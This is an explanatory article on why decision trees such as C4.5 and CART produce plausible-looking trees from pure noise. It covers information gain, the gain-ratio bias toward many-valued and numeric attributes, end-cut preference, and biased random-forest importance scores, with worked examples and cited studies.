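# Decision trees fitted to random data: why they look like explanations, and what tree structure is evidence for

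## How a decision tree is learned, and what it makes of random data

A decision tree is an ordered set of questions about a case that leads to a prediction. The user starts at the first question, called the root, follows the branch that matches each answer, and stops at a leaf, which gives the prediction. The properties used in the questions are called attributes, and the outcome to predict is called the class. Medicine adopted decision trees early. Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, lists trees for heart attacks, chest pain, asthma, diabetes and tooth decay, and says they appeal to clinicians because they resemble clinical thinking, which relies more on clusters of signs and symptoms than on arithmetic scores.

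Computer programs build these trees from past cases with known classes. One of the best known is C4.5, which the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan published in 1993. Such programs usually produce a tree even when the class is unrelated to every attribute. A tree built from coin flips looks much like one built from patient records, with equally definite questions and counts of supporting cases beside its leaves. This happens because of how the program builds the tree, and an example with fourteen cases is enough to show it.

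### How C4.5 grows a tree

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) introduces ID3, the predecessor of C4.5, with a table of fourteen Saturday mornings. Each morning has four attributes: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and windy (true or false). The class is whether the morning suits some unspecified activity. Nine of the mornings are suitable and five are not.

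The program needs a number for how mixed a group of cases is, and it uses entropy, in bits. For a set of cases $D$ in which a proportion $p(D,j)$ belongs to class $j$,

$$\mathrm{Info}(D) = -\sum_{j} p(D,j)\,\log_2 p(D,j).$$

Entropy is 0 for a group with only one class and 1 bit for a group split evenly between two classes. The mornings, split nine to five, have an entropy of 0.940 bits, so they start out almost as mixed as they could be.

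A split is a question at one node that divides its cases into groups $D_1,\dots,D_k$. Information gain is the fall in entropy that the split produces, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{Gain}(D,T) = \mathrm{Info}(D) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\mathrm{Info}(D_i).$$

Seven mornings have high humidity. Three of them are suitable and four are not, which gives that group an entropy of 0.985 bits. The other seven have normal humidity, and six of them are suitable, for an entropy of 0.592. The groups are the same size, so the average entropy is 0.788, and splitting on humidity gains 0.940 − 0.788, or about 0.15 bits. Splitting on outlook gains more, 0.246 bits, largely because all four overcast mornings are suitable and that group's entropy is zero.

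Gain has a known weakness for attributes with many values. Quinlan's extreme case is an attribute with random values, so many of them that no two cases share one; a serial number would do. Splitting on it puts every case in a group of its own, drives the entropy to zero and earns the largest gain possible, and the result is useless for the next case that comes along. C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself,

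$$\mathrm{Split}(D,T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\log_2 \frac{|D_i|}{|D|},$$

and the quotient is the gain ratio. Among the splits with at least average gain, the program takes the one with the highest gain ratio. For the fourteen mornings the figures are these:

| Attribute | Information gain (bits) | Split information (bits) | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| outlook | 0.246 | 1.577 | 0.156 |
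| humidity | 0.151 | 1.000 | 0.151 |
| windy | 0.048 | 0.985 | 0.049 |
| temperature | 0.029 | 1.557 | 0.019 |

Only outlook and humidity have above-average gain, and outlook has the slightly higher gain ratio. The correction is milder than it sounds. A serial number on these fourteen cases would still beat outlook, because its gain of 0.940 divided by its split information of $\log_2 14$, about 3.81, gives a ratio of 0.247.

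With outlook at the root, C4.5 repeats the whole procedure inside each group as if that group were the entire data set. The overcast group needs no further question. Among the five sunny mornings humidity separates the classes perfectly, and among the five rainy ones windy does. So windy, which was close to worthless at the root, becomes a perfect question one level down, and temperature never appears. The finished tree has eight nodes and classifies all fourteen mornings correctly. C4.5 is a greedy learner: it takes the best-scoring split at each node and never goes back on it, so a better tree may exist that it will not find. (Its ancestor from the 1960s, Hunt's Concept Learning System, did look a few levels ahead before choosing, at a considerable cost in computation.)

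Numeric attributes need a threshold. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* describes sorting the cases by the attribute and trying the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values. An attribute with $N$ distinct values at a node offers $N-1$ possible cuts, and the best one competes with the other attributes. The University of Regina's *Factors Affecting Golf* runs C4.5 on a version of the Saturday data in which temperature and humidity are numeric and the activity is golf. The five sunny days have humidity readings of 70, 70, 85, 90 and 95, with golf only on the two days at 70. The midpoint of the gap is 77.5, but C4.5 prints the cut as 75 because it reports a value that occurs somewhere in the data. Any number from 70 up to just under 85 would have divided those five days equally well, so the printed 75 is mostly a by-product of which days happened to be in the table,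 even though it looks like a finding about golf weather.

Numeric attributes also have an unfair advantage over those with fixed categories, because their thresholds can be chosen freely. To offset this, Quinlan's program has, since Release 8 in 1996, subtracted $\log_2(N-1)/|D|$ bits from the gain of any numeric split, where $N$ is the number of different values the attribute takes at the node and $|D|$ is the number of cases there. The penalty is about 0.066 bits for 100 cases with 100 different values, and it doesn't apply to yes/no attributes.

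C4.5 prints a count in brackets beside each leaf. A leaf marked (3.0) received three training cases, all of the class it predicts, while one marked (4.0/2.0) received four and misclassifies two. The counts have a decimal point because the program can split a case with a missing value into fractions and send them down several branches. On the golf data, the leaves hold 4, 2, 3, 2 and 3 cases, with no errors. These counts come from the cases that built the tree. C4.5's companion program for turning trees into rules rates accuracy more cautiously. It gives the rule "sunny and humidity above 75, so no golf" an accuracy of 63 per cent, although the rule is right on all three of its cases.

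Growth stops at a node when all its cases belong to one class, or when no available split has any gain. Until then the program keeps splitting, and a single bad record can cause extra splits. Quinlan notes that if the third Saturday morning had been recorded with the wrong class, the smallest tree that fits all fourteen mornings would have twelve nodes instead of eight. C4.5 therefore finishes with pruning, which replaces parts of the tree with leaves when those parts don't seem to help prediction.

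### A hundred coin flips with a class attached

Now take 100 cases made of nothing but coin flips. For each case, toss a fair coin ten times to fill in ten yes/no attributes, and toss it once more for the class. This is pure noise, meaning data in which the class is statistically independent of all the attributes together. "Together" carries some weight here. If the class were "yes" exactly when the first two attributes agreed, neither of them alone would say anything about it, and yet the pair would settle it. In pure noise no combination helps. (Quinlan's papers mostly use "noise" for something milder, namely errors in the recording of attributes or classes that do have a relation.)

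No classifier can beat 50 per cent on new cases of this kind. Let $f$ be any rule that turns a combination of attribute values $x$ into a predicted class. Whatever $x$ is, the class $Y$ is still a fair coin, so

$$P\big(f(X)=Y\big)=\sum_{x}P(X=x)\,P\big(Y=f(x)\big)=\sum_{x}P(X=x)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12 .$$

The argument applies to a single leaf as well as to a tree with hundreds of nodes. Either may get 45 or 55 per cent of a particular batch of new cases right, but only by chance.

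At the root, C4.5 still calculates a gain for each of the ten attributes from the sample. As Quinlan pointed out in 1986, a random attribute shows an apparent gain unless the class proportions are exactly equal in every group it creates, which is uncommon. Even in the most favourable arrangement, where the sample has 50 cases of each class and the attribute also divides it 50–50, the two groups match exactly only about one time in six. With less convenient totals, such as 47 heads and 53 tails, an exact match is usually arithmetically impossible.

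Chance imbalances between the groups are typically small. If the "heads" group has 30 cases of class "yes" and 20 of "no", and the "tails" group has the reverse, the gain is 0.029 bits, the same as for temperature in the Saturday morning data. But C4.5 sets no minimum gain for treating a split as real. It compares the ten random attributes with one another and puts the best one at the root (this creates a selection effect that needs separate treatment). It then repeats the search in two groups of around 50 cases, and again in groups of around 25, where chance imbalances are proportionally larger.

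Ten yes/no attributes allow 1,024 combinations, so few of the 100 cases will share all ten values. On average there will be about five matching pairs, and in about half of them the two cases will belong to different classes. A tree must get one case wrong in each of those mismatched pairs, but it can separate the rest. If it kept splitting until no attribute could distinguish the remaining cases, with no other stopping rule and no pruning, it could therefore get about 97 or 98 of its 100 training cases right, but it would get only half of new cases right.

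Frank (2000), in *Pruning Decision Trees and Lists*, reports an experiment very close to this set-up. He generated 100 cases with ten random binary attributes and a random class, half of them in each class, and grew a tree on two thirds of the cases, using information gain to choose the splits. The correct result is a single leaf predicting the more common class, because a reader would rightly conclude from it that the attributes carry no information. Instead, the tree was large. Pruning it against the remaining third of the cases made it smaller but did not reduce it to a single leaf. Frank then repeated the experiment 100 times at each of ten sample sizes, and the pruned trees were on average too large at every size.

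### Prediction, description and cause

The problem with such a tree depends on how someone reads it. Frank distinguishes between using a learned model to predict future cases and using it to analyse the domain that the data came from. A model must represent the domain accurately to be useful for analysis, which makes it useful for prediction too, but many models that predict well cannot be used for analysis. "Analysis" covers both claims about associations in the population and much stronger claims about causes.

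A tree that Marshall redraws from a study of undiagnosed diabetes illustrates the difference. The tree sorts people into seven leaves. Four are high-risk, meaning that more than 5 per cent of the people in them have undiagnosed diabetes. One high-risk leaf contains people over 45 who are not obese and have high blood pressure.

Someone who reads the tree as a rule for predicting will send those people for a blood test. For this purpose, only the tree's accuracy on people outside the study matters, not why its questions work or whether other questions would have worked equally well.

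Read as a description, the same branch is a factual claim that among people over 45 who are not obese, those with high blood pressure have undiagnosed diabetes more often than those without. The claim is about the general population, including people nobody examined. However the tree is used, it is true only if the difference exists outside the sample.

The causal reading makes the still stronger claim that high blood pressure, or whatever produces it, helps cause diabetes, so changing it would change the risk. A tree contains only counts of patients with particular characteristics, and those counts don't show what would happen if someone lowered a patient's blood pressure.

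Even the description is easy to get wrong, as Marshall shows with Boolean algebra. The tree classifies everyone over 45 with high blood pressure as high-risk, whether or not they are obese, because it also puts everyone over 45 who is obese into a high-risk leaf. The branch includes "not obese" only because the tree had already split on obesity higher up, but this makes being slim look like part of the risk profile. A clinician who used the tree only to decide on blood tests would not be misled, since dropping "not obese" from the branch doesn't change who is sent for testing.

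As a predictor, the coin-flip tree is wrong on half of all new cases, but so is a single leaf or any other model, so the spurious splits do not reduce accuracy. An analyst who compared the tree's error with the leaf's would find a tie, and might keep the tree because it is more interesting. As a description of the population, the tree is wrong at every split, because the two groups being separated do not differ. A causal account of the splits would be explaining differences that do not exist. In this example, all the harm comes from trusting what the tree seems to reveal, which is also what leads people to prefer trees to less legible methods.

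### An old complaint

The first published algorithm of this family had description as its purpose. James Morgan and John Sonquist brought out Automatic Interaction Detection, or AID, in 1963, as a way to find homogeneous subgroups in survey data. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, gives its workings. AID predicts a number, such as income, instead of a class. It measures how mixed a node $t$ is by the sum of squared deviations from the node's mean,

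$$\phi(t)=\sum_{i\in t}\left(y_i-\bar y_t\right)^2,$$

and takes the split that makes the sum over the two new groups as small as possible. This is the same as making the sum of squares *between* the groups as large as possible, since the two add up to a fixed total. The search is wide. A categorical variable with $m$ values can divide a node in $2^{m-1}-1$ ways, so a survey question with ten possible answers offers 511 splits by itself. AID stops when the best split reduces the sum by less than some preset fraction of its value at the root. That rule sets a minimum size for an effect. It involves no estimate of how large a reduction the search would turn up if the outcome had nothing to do with the predictors.

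In 1972 Hillel Einhorn ran simulations that, according to Loh, showed that AID can severely overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in new data. Marshall recalls that Einhorn classed AID among "alchemical" methods and suggested that it may "make sense out of noise" because it imposes no functional form on the data. Doyle's criticism a year later was partly about correlated predictors, which are a different problem. In 1975 Bishop and colleagues objected that AID ignored sampling variability.

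The statistician George Barnard made the sharpest criticism in 1974. Barnard complained that sophisticated computer programs were filling social science with unsound analyses, singled out AID as a procedure that will find something significant in any data, and argued that such methods need validation. AID lacked a null distribution, which would show how high the best split's score climbs when the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. A University of Auckland thesis supplied part of it. The thesis derived the distribution of the largest between-groups sum of squares under the null hypothesis that all outcome values are independent draws from one normal distribution. It also tabulated the percentage points, so that users could check whether a split was unusual. Further tables, computed by direct enumeration and by simulation, covered rank-based versions of AID, which do not need the normal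 assumption.

All of those tables apply to one predictor at one stage of the analysis. A finished tree is the result of a complete AID run, which compares many predictors at each of many stages, and determining the significance of a complete run remained an open problem.

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when using trees for prediction. In an experiment in his 1986 paper, Quinlan took 551 chess positions described by 39 yes/no attributes, replaced more and more of the true values with random ones, grew a tree, and tested it on a freshly corrupted copy of the positions. When all the class labels were random, which makes the data pure noise in the sense used here, the error was 49.6 per cent. The program already guarded against irrelevant attributes by requiring each split to pass a chi-square test. Such a test can keep a tree small, but it cannot bring the expected error below 50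 per cent, for the reason given above.

In his 1993 book on C4.5, Quinlan used random data again to show why pruning is necessary. The attributes were random and binary, and the class was unrelated to them. The program grew a large tree that made more errors on new cases than a single leaf.

*Worse* may be surprising, given that in the coin-flip example the tree and the leaf tie. The difference comes from the balance of the classes. Suppose that a proportion $q$ of cases belongs to the commoner class. A lone leaf predicts that class every time and is wrong with probability $1-q$. A tree grown on noise hands out its predictions in roughly the proportions of the training data, $q$ to $1-q$, but with no relation to which case is which. It is wrong whenever prediction and class happen to differ, which has probability

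$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

This is greater than $1-q$ whenever $q$ is more than one half. With classes in the ratio 70 to 30, the leaf misclassifies 30 per cent of new cases and the tree 42 per cent. Comparing their error rates on new cases therefore reveals a spurious tree when the classes are unbalanced, but not when they are split 50–50, because the two rates are then equal.

The 1986 chess experiment shows a trace of this effect. When Quinlan corrupted the attributes but not the classes, the error rose to 30.3 per cent at a corruption level of 40 per cent, then fell to 25.9 per cent when every attribute value was random. Quinlan explains this with the formula above. At moderate levels of corruption, the program still found attributes that passed its test, and built trees that were of little use on new cases. At the highest levels no attribute passed, so the program simply predicted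 the more common class, which produced fewer errors.

Real data sets are rarely pure noise, but random attributes also make trees less accurate when mixed with informative ones. In the 1996 paper Quinlan took twenty standard data sets and added twenty random attributes to each, ten numeric and ten with ten categories. The error of the older release of C4.5 rose by an average of 12 per cent in relative terms. On a data set about colic it rose from 15.1 to 20.1 per cent, and the pruned trees doubled in size, from 20 nodes to about 40. Release 8, which penalises numeric thresholds, had almost the same error on the colic data with and without the random attributes (15.1 and 15.0 per cent). Across all twenty enlarged data sets, its trees were about a third smaller than the old release's and made 10 per cent fewer errors. The penalty only addresses chance fits that come from the free choice of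 a cut-point, so it does not apply to an attribute such as a coin flip, which has no cut-point.

More recently, Linden and Yarnold ran a test of this sort on several current methods in *Effect of Sample Size on Discovery of Relationships in Random Data* (2019). They generated ten random covariates for 1,000 observations and checked whether each method would correctly find no relationship with the outcome. They tested logistic regression, random forests, boosted regression, support vector machines and classification tree analysis, a tree method of their own. Only classification tree analysis found no relationship. They then drew subsamples of 250 and 500 observations, checked each fitted model on the observations left out, and got the same result.

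Yarnold's company, Optimal Data Analysis, LLC, develops the method that performed best, so independent replication would be useful. The design is a bigger limitation. All the subsamples came from the same 1,000 observations, so this is close to a single draw of noise examined at three sizes, and estimating how often a method finds structure in noise requires many independent draws. Evaluating a method also requires data with real structure, because a method can pass every test on noise by rarely splitting. Quinlan found in 1986 that a minimum gain high enough to keep irrelevant attributes out of the tree also kept out relevant ones.

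## Why some attribute always wins the split

C4.5 has to choose an attribute for the root. In the coin-flip example, it calculates the gain for each of ten attributes and picks the attribute with the largest. That gain tends to be larger than the gain of a single attribute chosen beforehand. A familiar story about investment advisers illustrates the difference.

An investor wants an adviser who can predict whether the stock market will close up or down. Each candidate predicts the result on fourteen days, and the investor hires anyone who is right on eleven or more. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has $2^{14}=16{,}384$ equally likely records, of which 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 470 contain eleven or more correct predictions. A guesser therefore passes with probability 470/16,384, or 0.0287, so the test is stricter than the usual 5 per cent standard in science.

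Now suppose that $n$ guessers apply and the investor looks only at the best record. If each passes with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

The probability that at least one guesser passes is $1-0.9713^{10}=0.253$ for ten guessers and 0.58 for thirty. With thirty such applicants, the investor will more likely than not hire someone with an excellent record and no ability. The pass mark of eleven was fine for judging one adviser but is far too low for judging the best of thirty.

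*Overfitting Explained* (1997) applies the same reasoning to model building. Most algorithms find the best of several components, then test whether it is good enough to add to the model. They compare its score with the distribution of scores that a single component would get by chance, but the highest of several independent scores tends to be higher than a single score. Useless components therefore look significant, and the algorithms add them.

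The formula assumes that the candidates are independent. If ten advisers all copy one another's predictions, they count as one, and the investor's risk stays at 0.0287. Coin-flip attributes are independent, so all ten count separately. Neighbouring thresholds on a numeric attribute produce nearly identical splits, so it is harder to say how many candidates numeric data provides.

### The winner's score, in bits

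Information gain is a familiar test statistic in unfamiliar units. Cross-tabulate an attribute with $k$ values against $c$ classes, and let $O_{ij}$ be the number of cases in each cell. If attribute and class were unrelated, the expected count $E_{ij}$ would be the row total times the column total, divided by the number of cases $N$. In these terms the gain is

$$\mathrm{Gain}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{O_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{O_{ij}}{E_{ij}},$$

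and the likelihood-ratio statistic, which statisticians use to test whether a table shows any association, is

$$G^2=2\sum_{i,j}O_{ij}\ln\frac{O_{ij}}{E_{ij}}=2N\ln 2\times\mathrm{Gain}.$$

When attribute and class are independent, $G^2$ follows approximately a chi-square distribution with $(k-1)(c-1)$ degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so a useless attribute has an expected gain of about

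$$\frac{(k-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

With 100 cases, the factor $2N\ln 2$ is 138.6. A yes/no attribute and a yes/no class give one degree of freedom, so the expected gain from a single coin-flip attribute is 1/138.6, or about 0.007 bits.

For the best of $n$ such attributes, the expected chi-square value is

$$\int_0^\infty\left(1-F(x)^n\right)dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that a single one stays below $x$. The integral comes to 1 for one attribute, 3.8 for the best of ten and 5.6 for the best of thirty. Dividing by 138.6 turns 3.8 into 0.027 bits. The winner at the root of the coin-flip tree therefore gains, on average, nearly four times as much as a coin-flip attribute chosen in advance.

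A gain of 0.027 bits is close to the 0.029 of the earlier example, where 60 per cent of one group of 50 and 40 per cent of the other belonged to class "yes". Searching through ten columns of coin flips ordinarily produces a difference of about twenty points, which people would write papers about if they found it between two groups of fifty patients. In one data set out of twenty, the winning attribute will have a chi-square value above 7.8, which corresponds to about 64 per cent "yes" in one group and 36 per cent in the other.

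Chance splits have higher gains near the bottom of a tree than near the top, because $N$ is smaller. In a node with 50 cases, the best of the nine remaining attributes gains about 0.05 bits on average. In a node with 25 cases, the best of eight gains about 0.10 bits, equivalent to one class making up roughly 68% of one branch and 32% of the other. The chi-square approximation is less accurate with so few cases, but the increase in gain is clear.

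Searching for the best split also does harm when one of the attributes is really related to the outcome. Suppose the coin-flip data has an eleventh attribute, and in the whole population 60 per cent of cases with one of its values are "yes", against 40 per cent with the other. In samples of 100 cases, this attribute's score varies a good deal, and it has to exceed the highest score among the ten coin flips. It is chosen for the root only a little more than half the time. In the remaining samples, a coin flip is at the root, and the real attribute is lower in the tree or missing.

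One defence against chance splits is to require a higher score when there are more candidates, as statistical corrections for multiple comparisons do. C4.5 does not do this. A single threshold would also not suit every column in an ordinary data set, because a column with many different values has more chances to score well by luck.

### Why attributes with many values win

The expected gain of a useless attribute is proportional to $k-1$. For two classes and 100 cases spread evenly over the attribute's values, the formula gives the following figures.

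| Values of the attribute | Expected gain from noise (bits) | Split information (bits) | Approximate gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.58 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 2.32 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 3.32 | 0.020 |

A random attribute with ten values, such as the last digit of a phone number, has nine times the expected gain of a coin flip and more than twice the expected gain of the best of ten coin flips. If the program chose between the phone digit and the ten coin flips by gain alone, it would put the digit at the root in nearly nine data sets out of ten.

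The gain ratio reduces the bias toward attributes with many values but doesn't remove it. Split information grows like the logarithm of the number of values, while the gain from noise grows like the number itself, so the gain ratio still rises down the last column. With the gain ratio, the phone digit would be chosen for the root over the ten coin flips in about a third of data sets, compared with one in eleven if all eleven useless attributes were equally likely to be chosen.

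In *Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, White and Liu (1994) showed by simulation that information gain, the gain ratio and a distance measure proposed by López de Mántaras in 1991 all favoured attributes with many values. They recommended measures based on the chi-square distribution because these automatically account for the number of values. For example, a chi-square value of 9 is unremarkable with nine degrees of freedom but would be rare with one.

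A year later, Kononenko (1995), in *On Biases in Estimating Multi-Valued Attributes*, found that as the number of values increases, the gain ratio rises for irrelevant attributes and falls for informative ones. It falls for informative attributes because the information gain is divided by the split information, which grows with the number of values. Suppose an attribute completely determines the class and gains one bit. With two equally common values, its gain ratio is 1. If the same attribute is recorded in finer detail, with ten equally common values, it still gains one bit, but its split information is 3.32 and its gain ratio drops to 0.30.

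Kononenko was also less impressed by chi-square tests than White and Liu were. The tests showed a similar bias, and they could not tell good attributes from better ones, presumably because any strongly informative attribute has a p-value of practically zero. Kononenko proposed scoring an attribute by how much it shortens a coded description of the data, a score that falls slightly as the attribute gains values. The disagreement is partly about what the tests are for. Testing whether an attribute has any relation to the class is a reasonable way to filter out noise, but a poor way to rank attributes that have all passed.

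C4.5 makes one branch for each value of a categorical attribute. CART, the program that Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, always makes two branches and searches through the ways of dividing the values between them. In *Classification and regression trees*, Loh (2011) uses 24 attributes to predict whether each of 93 cars has front-, rear- or four-wheel drive. One attribute, the manufacturer, has 31 values, which allow $2^{30}-1$ divisions at the root, more than a billion. RPART, a free version of CART, took a tenth of a second to build its tree without the manufacturer and over three hours with it.

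Including the manufacturer also changed RPART's tree, which had two splits, on fuel capacity and type of car, and now had none. RPART probably chose manufacturer for the root split on the training cases, then removed the whole tree when that split failed on cars left out. This can't fully explain the result, because QUEST, a program that picks its attributes by significance tests to avoid this bias, also ended up with no splits. C4.5's tree did not change, so the gain ratio was enough of a correction in this instance. Loh writes that the bias "affects the integrity of inferences drawn from the tree structure."

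Loh calls a tree program unbiased if, when no attribute is related to the class, every attribute has the same chance of being chosen. On the coin-flip data, an unbiased program chooses each of the ten attributes a tenth of the time, but it still always chooses one unless something else stops it.

### Numeric attributes and the price of a threshold

A numeric attribute with 100 distinct values offers 99 thresholds, but their scores are not independent. Moving the threshold past one case changes the two groups by only that case, so neighbouring thresholds have almost the same score. The improvement in the attribute's best score from having many thresholds to choose from can be calculated exactly only for large samples.

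Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that if the outcome is independent of every attribute, the probability that a CART tree splits its root on a continuous attribute rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the number of cases grows. A categorical attribute with a fixed set of values has a fixed number of possible splits, so its best chi-square score stays within the same range however large the sample becomes. A continuous attribute gains possible thresholds as cases are added. Sorting the cases by a random column puts their outcomes in random order, so the score of the best threshold depends on how far the running total of those outcomes strays from zero, allowing for the number of terms in it. The largest such excursion increases without limit as the sample grows, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

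It grows extremely slowly, though, on a scale of $2\ln\ln n$, which is 3.1 for a hundred cases and 5.3 for a million. The bias is still large in small samples, where an attribute with 99 thresholds competes with one that has a single possible split. Li and Melikechi's simulations used 200 cases, 25 continuous attributes and 25 yes/no attributes, and only ten of the fifty attributes had any effect. Random forests, which combine many trees grown on resampled data, regularly ranked all 25 continuous attributes above all of the yes/no ones, including the five yes/no attributes that had an effect.

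Quinlan's 1996 penalty addresses this problem directly. It applies the minimum description length principle to a hypothetical sender who must transmit the classes of all the training cases to someone who already knows their attributes. The sender transmits the tree, then corrections for the cases it gets wrong. A split is worthwhile if it shortens the corrections by more bits than it takes to describe the split. A split on a yes/no attribute only has to name the attribute, but a numeric split must also specify which of the $N-1$ thresholds to use, which takes another $\log_2(N-1)$ bits. Quinlan divides these extra bits by the number of cases at the node, and if no threshold on an attribute saves more bits per case than this, C4.5 does not consider the attribute there.

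The relation between gain and chi-square shows how severe the penalty is. For $|D|$ cases,

$$2|D|\ln 2\times\frac{\log_2(N-1)}{|D|}=2\ln(N-1).$$

The penalty for choosing a threshold is 9.2 chi-square units with 100 distinct values and 27.6 with a million. The gain from noise grows more slowly, like $2\ln\ln n$. This agrees with Quinlan's observation that a split on a random numeric attribute will seldom gain enough to exceed this penalty.

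But the penalty doesn't apply to yes/no attributes, so they have the advantage when random data contains both types. A random yes/no attribute almost always has a small positive gain, whereas most random numeric attributes end up below zero after the penalty. Ron Kohavi had pointed out to Quinlan that a test with only irrelevant numeric attributes would favor the new release, which was less likely to use any numeric attribute, so Quinlan made half the random attributes in his experiment categorical.

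### Where the cut falls

A threshold chosen from noise is often close to one end of the attribute's range, so that the split separates a handful of cases from all the rest. To see why, replace the ten coin-flip attributes with ten columns of random decimals, and keep 50 cases of each class. Sort the cases by one column. If the three lowest happen to be "yes", cutting them off leaves 47 "yes" and 50 "no" on the other side, and the gain is

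$$1-0.97\times 0.9993=0.031\ \text{bits}.$$

Three matching cases at the edge therefore score slightly higher than a division of the whole sample into 60 per cent against 40. Three matching cases turn up at a given end of a column about one time in four, and ten columns have twenty ends, so at least one end will almost certainly have them. A run of five, worth 0.052 bits, appears at one of the twenty ends in about two data sets out of three. The penalty in Release 8, 0.066 bits here, is larger than the gain from either run. A run of seven is needed to exceed it, and roughly one data set in five contains one.

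Breiman and colleagues noticed this pattern, known as *end-cut preference*, in their 1984 book. They proved that for any fixed fraction $\delta$, however small, the probability that the best cut on a noise attribute falls within the first or last $\delta$ of the cases tends to 1 as the sample grows. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian, 2024) shows how extreme the cuts are.

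Their set-up is the simplest in which a tree could go wrong. The outcome is a constant plus random error, $y_i=\mu+\varepsilon_i$, so the correct tree has no splits. There is a single attribute with a continuous distribution, the errors are independent of it, and their variance is finite (the exact condition is slightly stronger). CART chooses the cut that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, which for a yes/no outcome is equivalent to its usual criterion for classification, the Gini index. Let $\hat\imath$ be the number of cases below the chosen cut. Then for any $0<a<b<1$,

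$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}P\left(n^a\le\hat\imath\le n^b\right)\ \ge\ \frac{b-a}{e},$$

and the same bound holds for the number of cases above the cut.

The powers of $n$ make this result strong. Let $a$ shrink towards 0 and set $b=\tfrac12$. In large samples, the probability that the smaller group contains no more than $\sqrt n$ cases is then at least $0.5/e$ for each end, or 0.37 for both ends together. With 10,000 cases, that means a group of at most 100, which a cut picked at random would produce with probability of only about 0.02. Cattaneo and colleagues conjecture that the true limit for each end is $(b-a)/2$, which would raise 0.37 to 0.5.

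It would be natural to suppose that small groups win because their averages are erratic. They are erratic, but the criterion allows for that. The fall in squared error from a cut with $i$ cases below it is

$$\frac{i(n-i)}{n}\left(\bar y_L-\bar y_R\right)^2,$$

where $\bar y_L$ and $\bar y_R$ are the averages of the two groups, and the factor in front shrinks for small groups by just enough to cancel the extra variability. Taken alone, a cut after the third case has about the same distribution of scores as a cut through the middle.

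The best score is usually found near an end because the search gets more separate tries there than in the middle, and the best of many tries usually beats the best of a few. Moving the cut from the 5,000th case to the 5,001st changes almost nothing, while moving it from the first to the second doubles the size of the small group and can change its average completely. Roughly, the search gets one new try each time the smaller group doubles. Growing from 1 case to 5,000 takes about twelve doublings. More than six of these happen below 100 cases, and only the last covers the cuts that leave between a quarter and a half of the cases in the smaller group.

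The theorem concerns CART with one attribute and no minimum group size. It doesn't cover C4.5, which uses entropy, and most programs let the user set a minimum group size, which rules out the most extreme cuts. A later paper, *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025), finds that highly unbalanced splits persist with any fixed number of independent continuous attributes, and in trees built to find differences in how well a treatment works. They persist even when one half of the data is used to build such a tree and the other half to estimate the effects.

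Truly constant outcomes are rare, but the result also applies when attributes matter only in combination. A greedy learner judges attributes one at a time, so each of these attributes looks like noise at the root. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard, a numeric version of the class that depends only on whether two coin flips agree: the outcome tends to be high if two attributes are both above or both below their midpoints, and low otherwise. The correct first cut is at the midpoint, but CART will tend to cut near one end of an attribute's range. The attribute at the root is then relevant, but its threshold is due to chance.

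Hemant Ishwaran, who also studied end cuts mathematically, has argued that they can be useful because, when a program splits on noise, an end cut separates only a few cases and keeps the rest together for a better split further down. This is a sensible argument about prediction, and it explains why a tree can make several bad splits and lose little average accuracy. But it is little help to someone reading the tree, who still finds a meaningless attribute at the root with an exact-looking threshold.

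A lopsided split is weak evidence of noise. If the top split on a numeric attribute separates 2 per cent of the cases from the other 98, it is where a chance cut would most often fall. But real effects can also appear at the edge of a range, as they do with very high blood pressure, so the position of the cut isn't enough to tell whether the split is due to chance.

### Importance scores repeat the bias

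Many analysts train a forest of several hundred trees and read off a ranking of attributes by importance without ever looking at a tree. The usual importance score is the total reduction in impurity from an attribute's splits across the forest. Impurity is how mixed a node's cases are, measured by entropy, variance or the Gini index. If an attribute gets extra splits by chance, their apparent gains add to its importance score. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) lists the bias toward continuous and many-valued attributes among the known defects of this score, along with the tendency of correlated attributes to hide one another's importance.

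Li and Melikechi show that the bias remains even when every attribute affects the outcome. In one of their models the outcome is $Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$, where $X$ is continuous, $Z$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and all three terms have a variance of 1, so $X$ and $Z$ are equally important. But the importance scores of a fully grown tree converge to two thirds for $X$ and one third for $Z$. After one split on $Z$, it is constant within each branch and the tree can't split on it again. The tree keeps splitting on $X$ until no variation in $Y$ remains within any leaf, so the score for $X$ includes all the random error in $\varepsilon$ as well as the effect of $X$ itself.

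Their paper grew out of a medical problem. They had data on 306 patients with bladder cancer and wanted to predict survival at 18 months from 423 continuous measurements of microRNA (short molecules that regulate genes), the patient's age and the stage of the cancer. Stage has three levels and is a well-established predictor of survival, but over fifty runs a random forest gave it a median rank of 36th out of the 425 predictors.

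They fix this by adding a tiny random number to every value of each categorical attribute. A column of zeros and ones becomes a column of distinct numbers very close to zero or one, so it has as many possible thresholds as any continuous column. The median rank of stage then rose to first. In the simulations with 50 attributes, the probability that a forest ranks a real attribute above a useless one rose from 0.80 to 0.94 in the simplest setting. The noise barely changed prediction error on 51 benchmark data sets.

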